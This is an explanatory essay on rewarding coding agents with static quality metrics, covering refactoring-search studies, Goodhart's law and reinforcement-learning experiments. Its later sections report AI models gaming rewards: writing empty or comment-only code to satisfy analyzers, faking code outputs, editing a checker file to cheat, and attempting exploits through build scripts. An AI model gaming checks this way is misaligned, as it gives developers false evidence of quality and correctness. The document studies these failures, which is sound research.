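Ó Cinnéide and colleagues used an automated search to refactor JHotDraw, a graphics framework, so as to raise its score on LSCC, a measure of class cohesion. They also tracked TCC, another cohesion measure. For the first 25 refactorings, the two metrics mostly rose together. The search then began moving loosely connected fields up into parent classes that had no fields, and LSCC kept rising while TCC dipped slightly and then stayed flat. The researchers judged that programmers would consider these edits harmful. The rank correlation between the two metrics over all 33 refactorings was still 0.8, so someone checking only the correlation would not have noticed the problem.

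The researchers then changed the definitions to count a class's inherited methods and fields as its own, which the metrics' designers had treated as optional. This time the search raised TCC over the course of 91 refactorings, and the correlation between TCC and LSCC was −0.8.

A developer who wants to reward cohesion would therefore have to choose a formula, and the formula would determine which edits the agent learns. The variants of CBO that Child and colleagues compared pose the same problem.

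Rewarding only edits that improve two metrics at once would help somewhat, and would have blocked the moves that raised LSCC but not TCC. *An experimental search-based approach to cohesion metric evaluation* (Ó Cinnéide, Hemati Moghadam and colleagues, 2016), an extended version of the study, supports this idea. It covers ten systems and more than 78,000 refactorings, although its headline disagreement rate of 55% comes from the original experiment on eight systems. In the new experiments, it was generally easier for a search to improve a pair of metrics together than to improve one without the other. But agreement between two cohesion metrics does not show that either measures maintainability.

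### Metrics that are easy to improve

How much a metric changes depends partly on which edits are available. In the 2012 study, the search found 1,007 acceptable refactorings in JHotDraw but only 13 in JRDF, a system of similar size. Most of Code-Imp's refactorings involve inheritance, and 86% of JHotDraw's classes are subclasses, compared with 6% of JRDF's.

Mohan and Greer measured this effect for 23 metrics. They ran a separate genetic search for each metric on five open-source Java programs, repeated each search five times, and averaged the improvement relative to the metric's starting value. The table shows some of the results.

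| Metric | Counted as better | Average improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of elements marked `final` | Higher | 60% |
| Share of elements marked both `static` and `final` | Higher | 24% |
| Share of elements marked `static` | Lower | 17% |
| Weighted methods per class (WMC) | Lower | 7.6% |
| Direct class coupling | Lower | 1.1% |
| Lines of code | Lower | 0.3% |
| Average number of ancestors | Higher | 0.1% |
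| Number of files | Higher | 0% |

The metric that improved most can be improved just by adding Java's `final` keyword, which prevents later code from reassigning a variable, overriding a method or extending a class. This can prevent mistakes, but it doesn't simplify a complicated class, and it can get in the way of a programmer who later wants to extend that class. Coupling, which is more likely to affect maintenance, hardly changed.

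This is a problem for anyone who combines several metrics into one reward. If a developer adds up the relative changes with equal weights, as Mohan and Greer do within each of their objectives, a 60% gain from adding keywords counts more than 50 times as much as a 1.1% reduction in coupling. Most of the reward would then come from the metric that is easiest to change. Mohan and Greer also dropped the metrics that moved least, because they were looking for metrics that can drive a search. They did not test whether the resulting programs were easier to maintain.

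The table also depends on which direction they treat as better for each metric. They count an increase in ancestors as an improvement, but a penalty on DIT would count it as a fault. They also reward elements that are both `static` and `final` but penalize elements that are `static`, so making a `final` method `static` improves one score and worsens the other.

The exact percentages would be different for a coding agent. MultiRefactor has a ready-made edit for adding `final` but few ways to reduce coupling, whereas an agent could redesign the classes involved. But adding a keyword would still be much less work, so an agent that explores both is likely to find the keyword first.

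### Reorganizing a payment company's code

In the experiments above, nobody asked the people who maintained the programs what they thought of the results. Schröder, van der Feltz and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Software Re-Modularization*, did so at Adyen, a payment company with more than 5.5 million lines of code in hundreds of modules. Each module is a package of Java classes. The search looked for classes to move from one module to another, and it had four objectives:

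- reduce coupling, the total number of dependencies between modules
- increase cohesion, the number of dependencies inside a module divided by the largest number possible
- move as few classes as possible
- reduce the estimated cost of recompiling the code after typical changes

They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that looks for a *Pareto front* instead of combining the objectives into a single score. A Pareto front is a set of solutions that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. It contains compromises as well as solutions that do very well on one objective.

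| Objectives in the search | Largest gain in cohesion | Largest gain in coupling | Largest gain in recompiling cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 205% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| One at a time | 530% | 6.0% | 1.6% |

The large gains in cohesion came largely from creating many new modules with only a few classes in each. A module of 20 classes has 380 possible dependencies, since each class could depend on 19 others. If each class depends on three others in the module, cohesion is 60/380, or 16%. A module of two classes, one of which depends on the other, has one of two possible dependencies, so its cohesion is 50%. Breaking up a module therefore raises the score even if the module was well designed.

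After 72 hours, the coupling and recompiling scores had leveled off, but cohesion was still rising. Schröder and colleagues believe it would have kept rising until every module contained a single class, a structure they say developers would not accept. They concluded that the search could raise this score greatly without improving the codebase, and that the formula does not accurately represent cohesion. The formula was also the most common measure of cohesion in the earlier research they reviewed. The gain was 205% with all four objectives and 530% with cohesion alone, so the other objectives limited the problem but did not remove it.

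Schröder and colleagues then showed 13 small groups of suggested moves to 11 of the company's developers, most of whom had recently worked on the classes in question. They had kept only suggestions that involved at most ten classes and improved at least two of the three quality scores. With one exception for coupling, a suggestion could not make the third score worse.

The developers agreed that the classes in all 13 suggestions were in the wrong place, except for one of the two people who reviewed the fifth suggestion. They considered only seven of the 13 proposed destinations at least partly right, and four of the suggestions were ready to implement. They rejected every proposal to create a new module. Some of their objections depended on facts that no structural metric measures. For example, one destination was already being split up, and some classes were obsolete and needed to be deleted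 rather than moved.

The 13 out of 13 result is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because developers might also agree that many randomly chosen classes are in the wrong module. If the result is taken at face value, the search was good at finding problems but much worse at solving them, which would make it useful for flagging code for a developer to review. A reward has to measure whether the solution is right, and about half of the solutions that improved the scores here were wrong even after filtering.

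The recompiling score did better. Schröder and colleagues report that developers approved the suggestions that mainly improved it, and that improving it required the fewest moves. Unlike cohesion, it estimates something that directly slows the company's work, since a full build took almost an hour.

### What happens to metrics when developers improve a design

The searches show that a metric can improve when the design does not. Two studies tested whether metrics improve when developers say they have improved the design.

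In *Improving Code* (2018), Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota searched the messages of more than 300 million GitHub commits for mentions of cohesion, coupling, complexity or readability. Manual checks left 1,282 commits to Java projects in which the developer clearly intended to improve one of these qualities. They measured the classes before and after each commit.

The metrics usually did not improve. In commits meant to reduce coupling, CBO fell in 16% of the modified classes and RFC in 22%. In commits meant to reduce complexity, WMC fell in only 13% of the modified classes and rose slightly overall.

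One developer tried to reduce a class's cyclomatic complexity by breaking up an 834-line method that handled every kind of statement in a programming language. The developer moved the code for each kind into its own method, creating 42 new methods. Pantiuchina and colleagues considered the result easier to read and reuse, but the class's WMC rose from 25 to 173. Part of this increase illustrates Shepperd's objection, because every new method adds one to the total. That accounts for only 42 of the 148 additional points, so the commit must also have added decisions, or one of the measurements is wrong.

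In another commit, a developer wanted to decouple two classes of a mobile app. One class had been creating objects of the other directly, and the developer replaced this with a call to a method that returns such an object. Later changes to how the object is created would affect only one place. The number of dependencies did not fall, and average CBO and RFC across the three modified classes rose by 16% and 54%. Pantiuchina and colleagues say most of the disagreements about coupling were of this kind. The developers wanted to contain future changes, which the metrics don't capture because they count only present connections.

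These percentages probably make the metrics look worse than they are. A commit can modify up to five files when the developer was targeting only one, and a class whose CBO stayed the same counts as not improved. The figures cover only modified classes, so they leave out the new ones created when a developer splits up a large class. A commit message is also evidence only of what the developer intended, which the commit may not have achieved. When Pantiuchina and colleagues compared these commits with 300 ordinary ones, CBO changed more favorably in the commits about coupling, although the difference was small at most. WMC changed less favorably in the commits about complexity than in ordinary commits.

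*Do Design Metrics Capture Developers Perception of Quality?* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2019) reported more favorable results from 1,245 commits in which developers said they were improving a quality such as coupling or complexity, and in which two tools both detected refactorings. The study measured only the refactored files, which removes some of the noise in the earlier study. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting fell when developers said they were reducing complexity. Coupling between objects (CBO) fell when they said they were reducing coupling, and depth of inheritance tree (DIT) fell when they said they were improving inheritance.

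The evidence is much stronger for complexity than for coupling between objects (CBO) or depth of inheritance tree (DIT). AlOmar and colleagues state that they require a p-value below 0.005, but they also describe p-values of about 0.04 as significant, including those for CBO and DIT. They ran 27 tests, so one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The results for cyclomatic complexity and nesting meet the 0.005 threshold.

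RFC rose significantly when developers reduced complexity, because they often moved methods up into a parent class, which gave the subclasses more inherited methods. A penalty on RFC would therefore have counted against many of these simplifications, even though RFC did better than the other established metrics in Xu and colleagues' size-controlled study. AlOmar and colleagues used Understand's narrower version of RFC, so the standard definition might give a different result.

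### Engineers' ratings of designs

In *Search-based Refactoring*, Simons, Singer and White (2015) asked software engineers to rate how understandable, reusable and flexible a design was. Each engineer saw one of ten class diagrams, five for a cash machine and five for a cruise booking system. The researchers then compared 49 responses with five metrics, including the number of classes and the coupling between them. The metrics were either common in search-based refactoring or similar to those in use.

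None of the 15 correlations, which ranged from −0.27 to 0.20, was statistically significant. Simons and colleagues concluded that the metrics would not help to improve these qualities, but the data are too limited to support such a firm conclusion. With 49 responses, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The strongest, between coupling and understandability, was −0.27 and in the expected direction, with more coupled designs rated as harder to understand. There were also only ten designs, and each engineer rated just one, so differences between strict and generous raters add a lot of noise.

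In their written explanations, 22 engineers said they needed more than the diagram when asked about understandability, such as how the system behaves or what its requirements are. Others based their ratings on whether the classes had clear names, had sensible responsibilities and corresponded to things in the real problem. A search could rename every class at random without changing any of the five metrics. For reusability, 24 said the answer depended on the problem. A few mentioned coupling, so the metrics had some relevance to them, but most of what the engineers wanted to know was not in the design's structure.

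### Where metric-guided refactoring worked

The most favorable result comes from a study by Ivers and colleagues, described in *MORCoRA* (Chen and Hayashi, 2024), that had a narrower goal. It searched for refactorings that would separate one part of a software system from the rest. The refactorings it found reduced the dependencies hindering that separation by more than 87%, and developers who evaluated the recommendations accepted 84% of them.

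This acceptance rate is much higher than Adyen's, possibly because the goals differed. Adyen searched for changes that would lower coupling throughout a codebase, on the assumption that less is generally better. Ivers and colleagues counted only the dependencies that prevented a particular separation, so removing one brought the code closer to a change the developers wanted. Tying a metric to a specific task in this way leaves less room for edits that improve the score without helping anyone. But someone has to choose the task and identify the relevant dependencies first, and a general reward for a coding agent would not include that step.

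Researchers have also tried to get more sensible refactorings from general searches by adding an objective for meaning. Chen and Hayashi give the example of moving a `study()` method from a `Student` class to a `Car` class, which could improve a structural metric but makes no sense. Their tool, MORCoRA, therefore favors moves between classes that have similar vocabulary and depend on each other. They cite earlier work in which this objective led to more meaningful recommendations. MORCoRA also recommends reviewers for each set of changes, on the assumption that a person will check the changes before anyone applies them.

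Some evidence suggests that refactoring reduces later work. In their review of earlier research, AlOmar and colleagues cite a case study by Geppert and colleagues (2005) in which, after a refactoring, customers reported fewer defects and changes took less effort. Moser and colleagues (2008) found that refactoring made an agile team more productive. Wilking and colleagues (2007), however, found that refactoring had no clear effect on how long programmers took to remove planted defects or add new features.

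These three studies measured outcomes much closer to maintainability than a metric is, but they tested refactoring in general, not searches for better scores. A programmer who refactors code can use information that the metrics don't capture, such as which features customers will ask for next. None of the search experiments above tested whether programmers could change a program faster after an algorithm had optimized it.

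## Why optimization weakens the link between a metric and quality

At Adyen, the cohesion score kept rising after the search had stopped finding modules that developers would accept. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

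- *Regressional*: choosing the code with the best score also means choosing code whose score is too flattering.
- *Extremal*: optimization reaches scores outside the range in which anyone had observed the relationship.
- *Causal*: changing the metric does not change the goal, because their correlation had another source.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims exploits the metric.

Some of these only waste effort, while others make the code worse.

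### Keeping the best of 16 solutions

Suppose that an agent writes 16 solutions to a task and a developer keeps the one with the lowest cyclomatic complexity. Assume that simplicity (low complexity) and quality are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.2. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of simplicity comes with 0.2 standard deviations of quality, so the expected gain in quality is

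0.2 × 1.77 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

The metric improves five times as much as quality does, and the chosen solution is still worse than average about 36% of the time. Choosing from 1,000 solutions would raise the expected gain in quality to only 0.65 standard deviations, because the best metric score among 1,000 solutions is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

This is the regressional form, and it is fairly harmless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality always rises with the proxy. The developer gets less improvement than the metric indicates, but still gets some.

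The calculation assumes that the correlation of 0.2 holds among one agent's solutions to the same task, whereas published correlations mostly come from comparing modules that do different jobs. It also assumes that the solutions differ in quality. If all 16 are about equally easy to maintain, 0.35 standard deviations is a tiny improvement.

Under joint normality, an extra standard deviation of simplicity predicts the same gain in quality at the extremes as near the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the metric's errors instead have a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. With code, this could happen if most of the few solutions with exceptionally low complexity were that simple because they left something out.

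Finally, the reason simplicity and quality are correlated matters in training because the agent learns to write different code, but it doesn't matter when the developer is choosing among finished solutions.

### When the correlation comes from size

In the earlier partial correlation example, size had a correlation of 0.6 with defects. If the metric is linked to defects only through size, its correlation with them is 0.48. Manheim and Garrabrant call this structure an "ignored shared cause", in which two quantities that both depend on a third are uncorrelated whenever the third is fixed.

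Now suppose that all 16 solutions have the same length. The metric then has zero correlation with defects, so the expected gain is 0 × 1.77 = 0. Drawing a thousand samples would not help, nor would training the agent to lower the metric at constant size. The gain is also zero if, as Evanco argued, design affects defects through size.

If the solutions differ in length, choosing the lowest-scoring one favors shorter solutions. With the same correlations, this would reduce defects by 0.48 × 1.77 ≈ 0.85 standard deviations. Choosing the shortest solution would reduce them by 0.6 × 1.77 ≈ 1.06, so the metric would be a worse guide than a line count. Both figures assume that shorter solutions to the same task have fewer defects, which is doubtful if they are shorter because they omit input checks.

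Controlling for size also leaves other shared causes in place, such as the intricate tax law in the earlier billing example. In the causal form as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, someone intervenes on the metric itself, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. An agent that has learned which constructs the tool counts can intervene this way by writing the same logic with constructs it doesn't count.

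### Outside the range of human code

The extremal form can occur even when lower complexity does make code easier to understand, up to a point. Suppose a program needs 24 decisions, which a programmer can divide among any number of functions. Let the effort of understanding each function be the square of its number of decisions, plus 4 for looking it up.

| Functions | Average cyclomatic complexity | Total effort |
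| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 580 |
| 4 | 7 | 160 |
| 12 | 3 | 96 |
| 24 | 2 | 120 |
| 48 | 1.5 | 216 |

If human programmers only wrote versions with 1 to 12 functions, researchers would correctly find that lower average complexity always went with less effort in the code they studied. An agent rewarded for low average complexity would continue past 12 functions, and the effort would rise again while the score kept improving. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate.

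Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial form with a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The developer who added a useless ten-branch case statement to lower a "modified" complexity score did much the same. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, just by changing the score in a way the designer had not considered.

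In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial behavior because their models were too weak. Coding agents now attempt it. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, documents attempted exploits that took 30 to 40 steps or more, including an attack through a build script, although none earned a reward.

### Whether any metric is safe to maximize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that nobody could game. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take. A proxy is *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy favors one and the true reward favors the other.

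A metric can be hackable even if it ranks every program correctly. Suppose solutions A, B and C have quality scores of 10, 9 and 0, and the metric gives them rewards of 10, 2 and 0. An agent that always writes B has an average quality of 9 and an average reward of 2. An agent that writes A half the time and C the other half has an average quality of 5 and an average reward of 5. Training on the metric would favor the less reliable agent.

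Skalse and colleagues proved that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same is true over the set of nearly optimal policies. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies an exception, which occurs when every policy on the list behaves like a mixture of the same two.

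No realistic complexity metric could be unhackable across all policies. But the definition is very strict, since one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their theorem means that a developer can't establish a metric's safety from its definition alone, and has to limit the set of policies or the amount of optimization.

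### Staying close to the original model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking. In this definition, a reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In one example, a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while cars drive normally. A policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

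They prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy and a correlation of r between them, the change is at least

(gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It grows especially fast when the new policy often does things that the old one almost never did.

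For the best of 16 samples, χ² is 16²/31 − 1 ≈ 7.26. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is

(1.77 − √(0.96 × 7.26)) / 0.2 ≈ −4.4.

So the theorem guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 4.4 standard deviations. The expected gain of 0.35 depended on assuming normality. Without that assumption, optimizing a metric that has a correlation of 0.2 with quality could seriously reduce quality. The theorem guarantees an improvement from choosing the best of 16 only if the correlation exceeds about 0.76, which is far higher than any of the size-controlled correlations between structural metrics and maintenance outcomes described earlier.

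Developers usually use a KL penalty to limit how far training moves a model. The penalty lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the original model had a true reward of 16.4, which fell to 9.2 when they optimized the proxy without a penalty. The true reward reached 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty. But both of these results use the best of several penalty strengths, chosen by true reward, which a developer relying on a proxy cannot measure.

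*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can also fail. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed enough, a model can earn a huge reward from rare outputs while barely diverging from the original model and without improving. A bounded reward prevents this. The reward for lowering a function's cyclomatic complexity is bounded because complexity cannot fall below 1, but an agent can still reach 1 by deleting something important.

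Another option is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward if the developer knows an upper bound on how much the proxy and the true reward differ. Nobody has established such a bound for a complexity metric.

### From learned rewards to computed ones

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this decline in a study of reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict what people prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of the human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized language models to score well on the smaller reward models and tracked the score from the large one. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

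For choosing the best of n samples, the true score followed

d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score declined less. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form. In their setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

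These curves are from 2022 and may not apply to complexity metrics. A reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar text, whereas a complexity tool counts branches correctly in any code. But the assumption that fewer branches mean better code may be wrong, and training can also lead an agent to write code for which no evidence supports that assumption.

More recent work studies rewards that a program computes, mostly checks that accept or reject an answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that random errors in such a check slow training but do not reverse it, as long as the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that this result does not extend to systematic errors. They trained models on arithmetic problems with a check that also accepted any answer containing a particular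 word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and their accuracy improved and then leveled off. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation code with made-up outputs, and their accuracy collapsed to almost zero. The check's initial error rate did not predict which outcome would occur.

A complexity metric's errors are systematic, since the tool gives the same misleading score to the same code every time. Egashira and colleagues mention static code checkers as a real source of such errors, although they tested only arithmetic. By analogy, the effect of a complexity reward would depend less on how often the metric is wrong than on what the agent learns to do from those errors. Learning to leave out error handling, for example, could do much more harm than learning to write slightly terser conditions.

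Adding an easy secondary reward can also make a model do worse on the main one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, trained on math problems without limits on its updates, focused too much on a rule-based formatting reward and became less accurate. A structural score added to a reward for passing tests has a similar role to that formatting reward.

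### The case for a weak metric

A small amount of optimization against a weak metric should still help if the metric correlates positively with quality. Suppose one update multiplies the probability of each solution by 1 + ε × m, where ε is small and m is how many standard deviations the solution's score is above the average. The average score then rises by ε standard deviations and average quality by r × ε standard deviations, where r is the correlation between score and quality. This holds for distributions of any shape, because r is by definition the average product of the standardized score and standardized quality.

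Training changes the agent's solutions, so quality keeps improving only while the metric and quality remain positively correlated among its current solutions. Giving the metric a small weight in the reward does not guarantee small training steps, because standardizing the rewards can cancel the effect of the weight.

Some experiments support this optimistic view. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one version for passing about three original tests per task and another for passing about a hundred extra tests instead. Some solutions earned rewards by passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, and close to half of those rewards went to code that was actually wrong. Yet after 400 steps with no KL penalty, the version trained on the extra tests was only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks, and the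 true difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Training on the original tests seemed to reward mistakes the model already made without teaching it to make more of them.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the file that checked the answers, which the models could edit. Six of the eight models improved at the puzzles and never learned to cheat. This changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models beforehand on example solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After further training, one of those six models cheated on 96% of the puzzles.

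These results suggest that a flawed reward does little harm when gaming it is rare or difficult compared with doing the work. Complexity metrics probably don't meet this condition. Models rarely rewrite a checking file, but they already leave out input checks. In *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Those exploits targeted tests, but the metric that improved most in Mohan and Greer's searches was also easy to improve, since it needed only an added keyword.

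The link also weakens with longer optimization and larger programs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested frontier models that repeatedly revised code to improve a measured score. After 10 steps, the score had improved without any improvement on held-out tasks in 26.4% of runs, and this rose to 57.8% after 100 steps. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' results on visible and hidden tests. The gap in the worst tenth of cases grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models still had gaps, but smaller ones. Zhang's small models and short tasks are therefore a favorable case.

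### What would have to be measured

A developer cannot tell from a rising reward whether quality is improving. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the complete record of a training run looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because the reward is the same in both cases. In an experiment designed to produce this failure, 99.4% of a small model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also used the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, accuracy reached 95.2%.

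An independent measure of maintainability would serve as the true label for a complexity metric. Researchers could give each solution to a maintainer, either a person or a separate agent, and record whether the maintainer makes the next change correctly and how much effort it takes. They would then need to correlate this measure with the metric among the agent's own passing solutions to the same task, holding code size constant. With about 190 independent solutions, they would detect a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five. They would have to repeat the measurement during training, because the correlation can disappear as the agent changes what it writes.

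The most direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, one with the structural reward and one without, and compare how easily maintainers can change their code. If the reward produced the gain of 0.35 standard deviations calculated above, about 130 solutions from each agent would be enough to detect it with the same reliability. If the correlation were only 0.06, the average that Xu and colleagues found for cyclomatic complexity after controlling for size, the same selection would produce a gain of about 0.11 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 1,400 solutions from each agent. Researchers should also train several copies of each agent, since training runs can differ by chance.

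## Experiments that put static quality scores in the reward

No published study appears to have trained a language model on cyclomatic complexity, CBO or DIT alone. The closest experiments reward a model for code in which a static analysis tool reports few rule violations. A limit on complexity is at most one of many rules in these rewards, so the experiments can show what happens when static scores are part of the reward, but they cannot isolate the effect of any one metric.

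Kadam reviewed 124 studies that trained models to write better code, and most aimed at speed or security. The minority that aimed at readability or maintainability relied on cleaned-up example code, ratings from other models, or analyzer findings. Only 15 of the 124 studies measured any qualities besides correctness and the ones they targeted, so most could not have shown whether, for example, a reward for security made code harder to read.

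### A reward built from many analyzers

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) built a scoring tool for Python that combines existing analyzers with their own checks. The tool follows a list of code weaknesses from the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, an industry body, and covers maintainability, security, performance and reliability. It uses Radon and Xenon to flag functions and classes whose cyclomatic complexity is too high. Code below their limits is not flagged, so lowering a function's complexity from 6 to 3 would normally not improve the score. Other checks look for unused variables, missing docstrings, weak hash functions, strings concatenated in a loop, and missing type annotations.

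The tool gives each finding a weight according to its severity: 0.5 for information, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of these weights, the quality score is

1 / (1 + W).

The first low-severity finding halves a perfect score, but the eleventh lowers it only from 0.091 to 0.083. A model therefore gains a lot by removing the last finding from nearly clean code and almost nothing by partly cleaning up a messy program.

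The full reward is

0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality,

where format checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code and correctness is the share of tests passed. The table shows what different programs would earn.

| Program | Format | Correctness | Quality | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes every test, no findings | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
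| Passes every test, one low finding | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fails every test, no findings | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Passes every test, one medium finding | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Passes every test, one critical finding | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A correct program gets a higher reward than a failing program with no findings only if the weights of the correct program's findings add up to less than 1.5. A single medium finding is enough to give the correct program the lower reward.

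This calculation may overstate the penalty. Robeyns and Aitchison describe the quality reward as the "average score" from their tool, without saying what they average. If the tool scored the four categories separately, one medium finding would leave three perfect scores and one of 0.29, for an average of 0.82. The correct program would then earn 0.91, well above the clean failure. Some averaging of this kind is plausible, because average quality scores were high even though none of the functions in the published examples has a docstring, an omission the tool can flag.

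### What the reward did to three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three open models with one to three billion parameters. They found standard benchmarks too simple to show differences between solutions on quality metrics, so they had a larger model write 200 Python problems. Each problem came with flawed starter code to improve. In one, the program only has to add up the priorities of some tasks, but the starter code also computes a cryptographic hash of every category name and writes to a log file that it never closes. Code like this gives a model many easy findings to remove, more than it would have when writing a new function.

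For each model, they compared training with the full reward to training without the quality part.

| Model | Quality score, without / with quality reward | Correctness, without / with quality reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 / 0.878 | 0.567 / 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 / 0.894 | 0.601 / 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 / 0.864 | 0.305 / 0.217 |

Quality scores rose for all three models, as expected, since the same tool provided both the reward and the test. Correctness rose for Qwen, stayed about the same for Llama, and fell by 29% for OLMo. The OLMo result contradicts the paper's conclusion that quality improved without loss of correctness. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the smaller differences could be noise.

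OLMo's trade of correctness for quality slightly raised its reward. The rise in quality added 0.5 × 0.073 ≈ 0.037, and the fall in correctness subtracted only 0.3 × 0.088 ≈ 0.026. GRPO may have made this worse because it compares solutions to the same problem. When all of them fail every test, or all of them pass, only quality and format provide a training signal. A weak model fails many problems completely, and on those problems training favors wrong answers that score higher on quality and format.

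To check for gaming, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of unlabeled solutions from the two versions of Qwen, in random order, and asked them to pick the higher-quality one. The raters chose the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is the best evidence that a reward based on static analysis can improve code in a way people notice, because the raters' opinions played no part in training.

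The test is weaker evidence about maintainability. It covered only Qwen, which also gained the most in correctness, and raters may have preferred some solutions because they worked. In one published pair, the program has to choose a sorting method by counting how many pairs of items are out of order. The version produced without the quality reward sorts the list before counting, so it always finds none. A rater who noticed this would have preferred the other version even if it was harder to maintain.

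The examples also suggest that cyclomatic complexity had little to do with the improvement. The paper includes four pairs of functions. If each condition, loop, comprehension and exception handler counts as one decision, both versions have the same complexity in three of the pairs (4, 3 and 8). In the fourth, complexity falls from 9 to 8 because the model with the quality reward left out a check for an empty list. The visible improvements are mostly type annotations, fewer unused imports and fewer redundant variables, although one of the improved functions imports an unused library and another computes an unused hash. Four examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a reward whose complexity rule applies only to unusually complex functions.

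### Quality as the only reward

The reward for correctness may have been too small for OLMo, but leaving it out can be much worse. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments that rewarded a model only for code without security defects. The model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments, in which an analyzer finds no defects.

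An agent can also score well on most alternative metrics by writing code that does nothing. An empty function has the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity, and an empty class can have zero coupling (CBO) and zero inheritance depth (DIT). Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output received a Maintainability Index of 100%.

Yao and colleagues therefore combined two signals in a framework called REAL:

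reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × correctness.

Correctness is the share of tests passed. Quality is 1 if the analyzer finds no defects and 0 if it finds any. Code that does not run gets a reward of −1. If correctness and quality have equal weight, a clean program that runs but fails every test gets 0.5, the same as a correct program whose only defect is a missing type annotation. The clean failure is no longer the best answer, since a program that is both correct and clean gets 1. Because quality is all or nothing, fixing nine out of ten defects does not raise the reward.

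Yao and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training with it generally produced more programs that passed both the tests and the analyzer than other methods, such as training on examples of good code. The same analyzer supplied the reward and measured quality, so the results show that the models learned to satisfy it but aren't independent evidence that the code was better.

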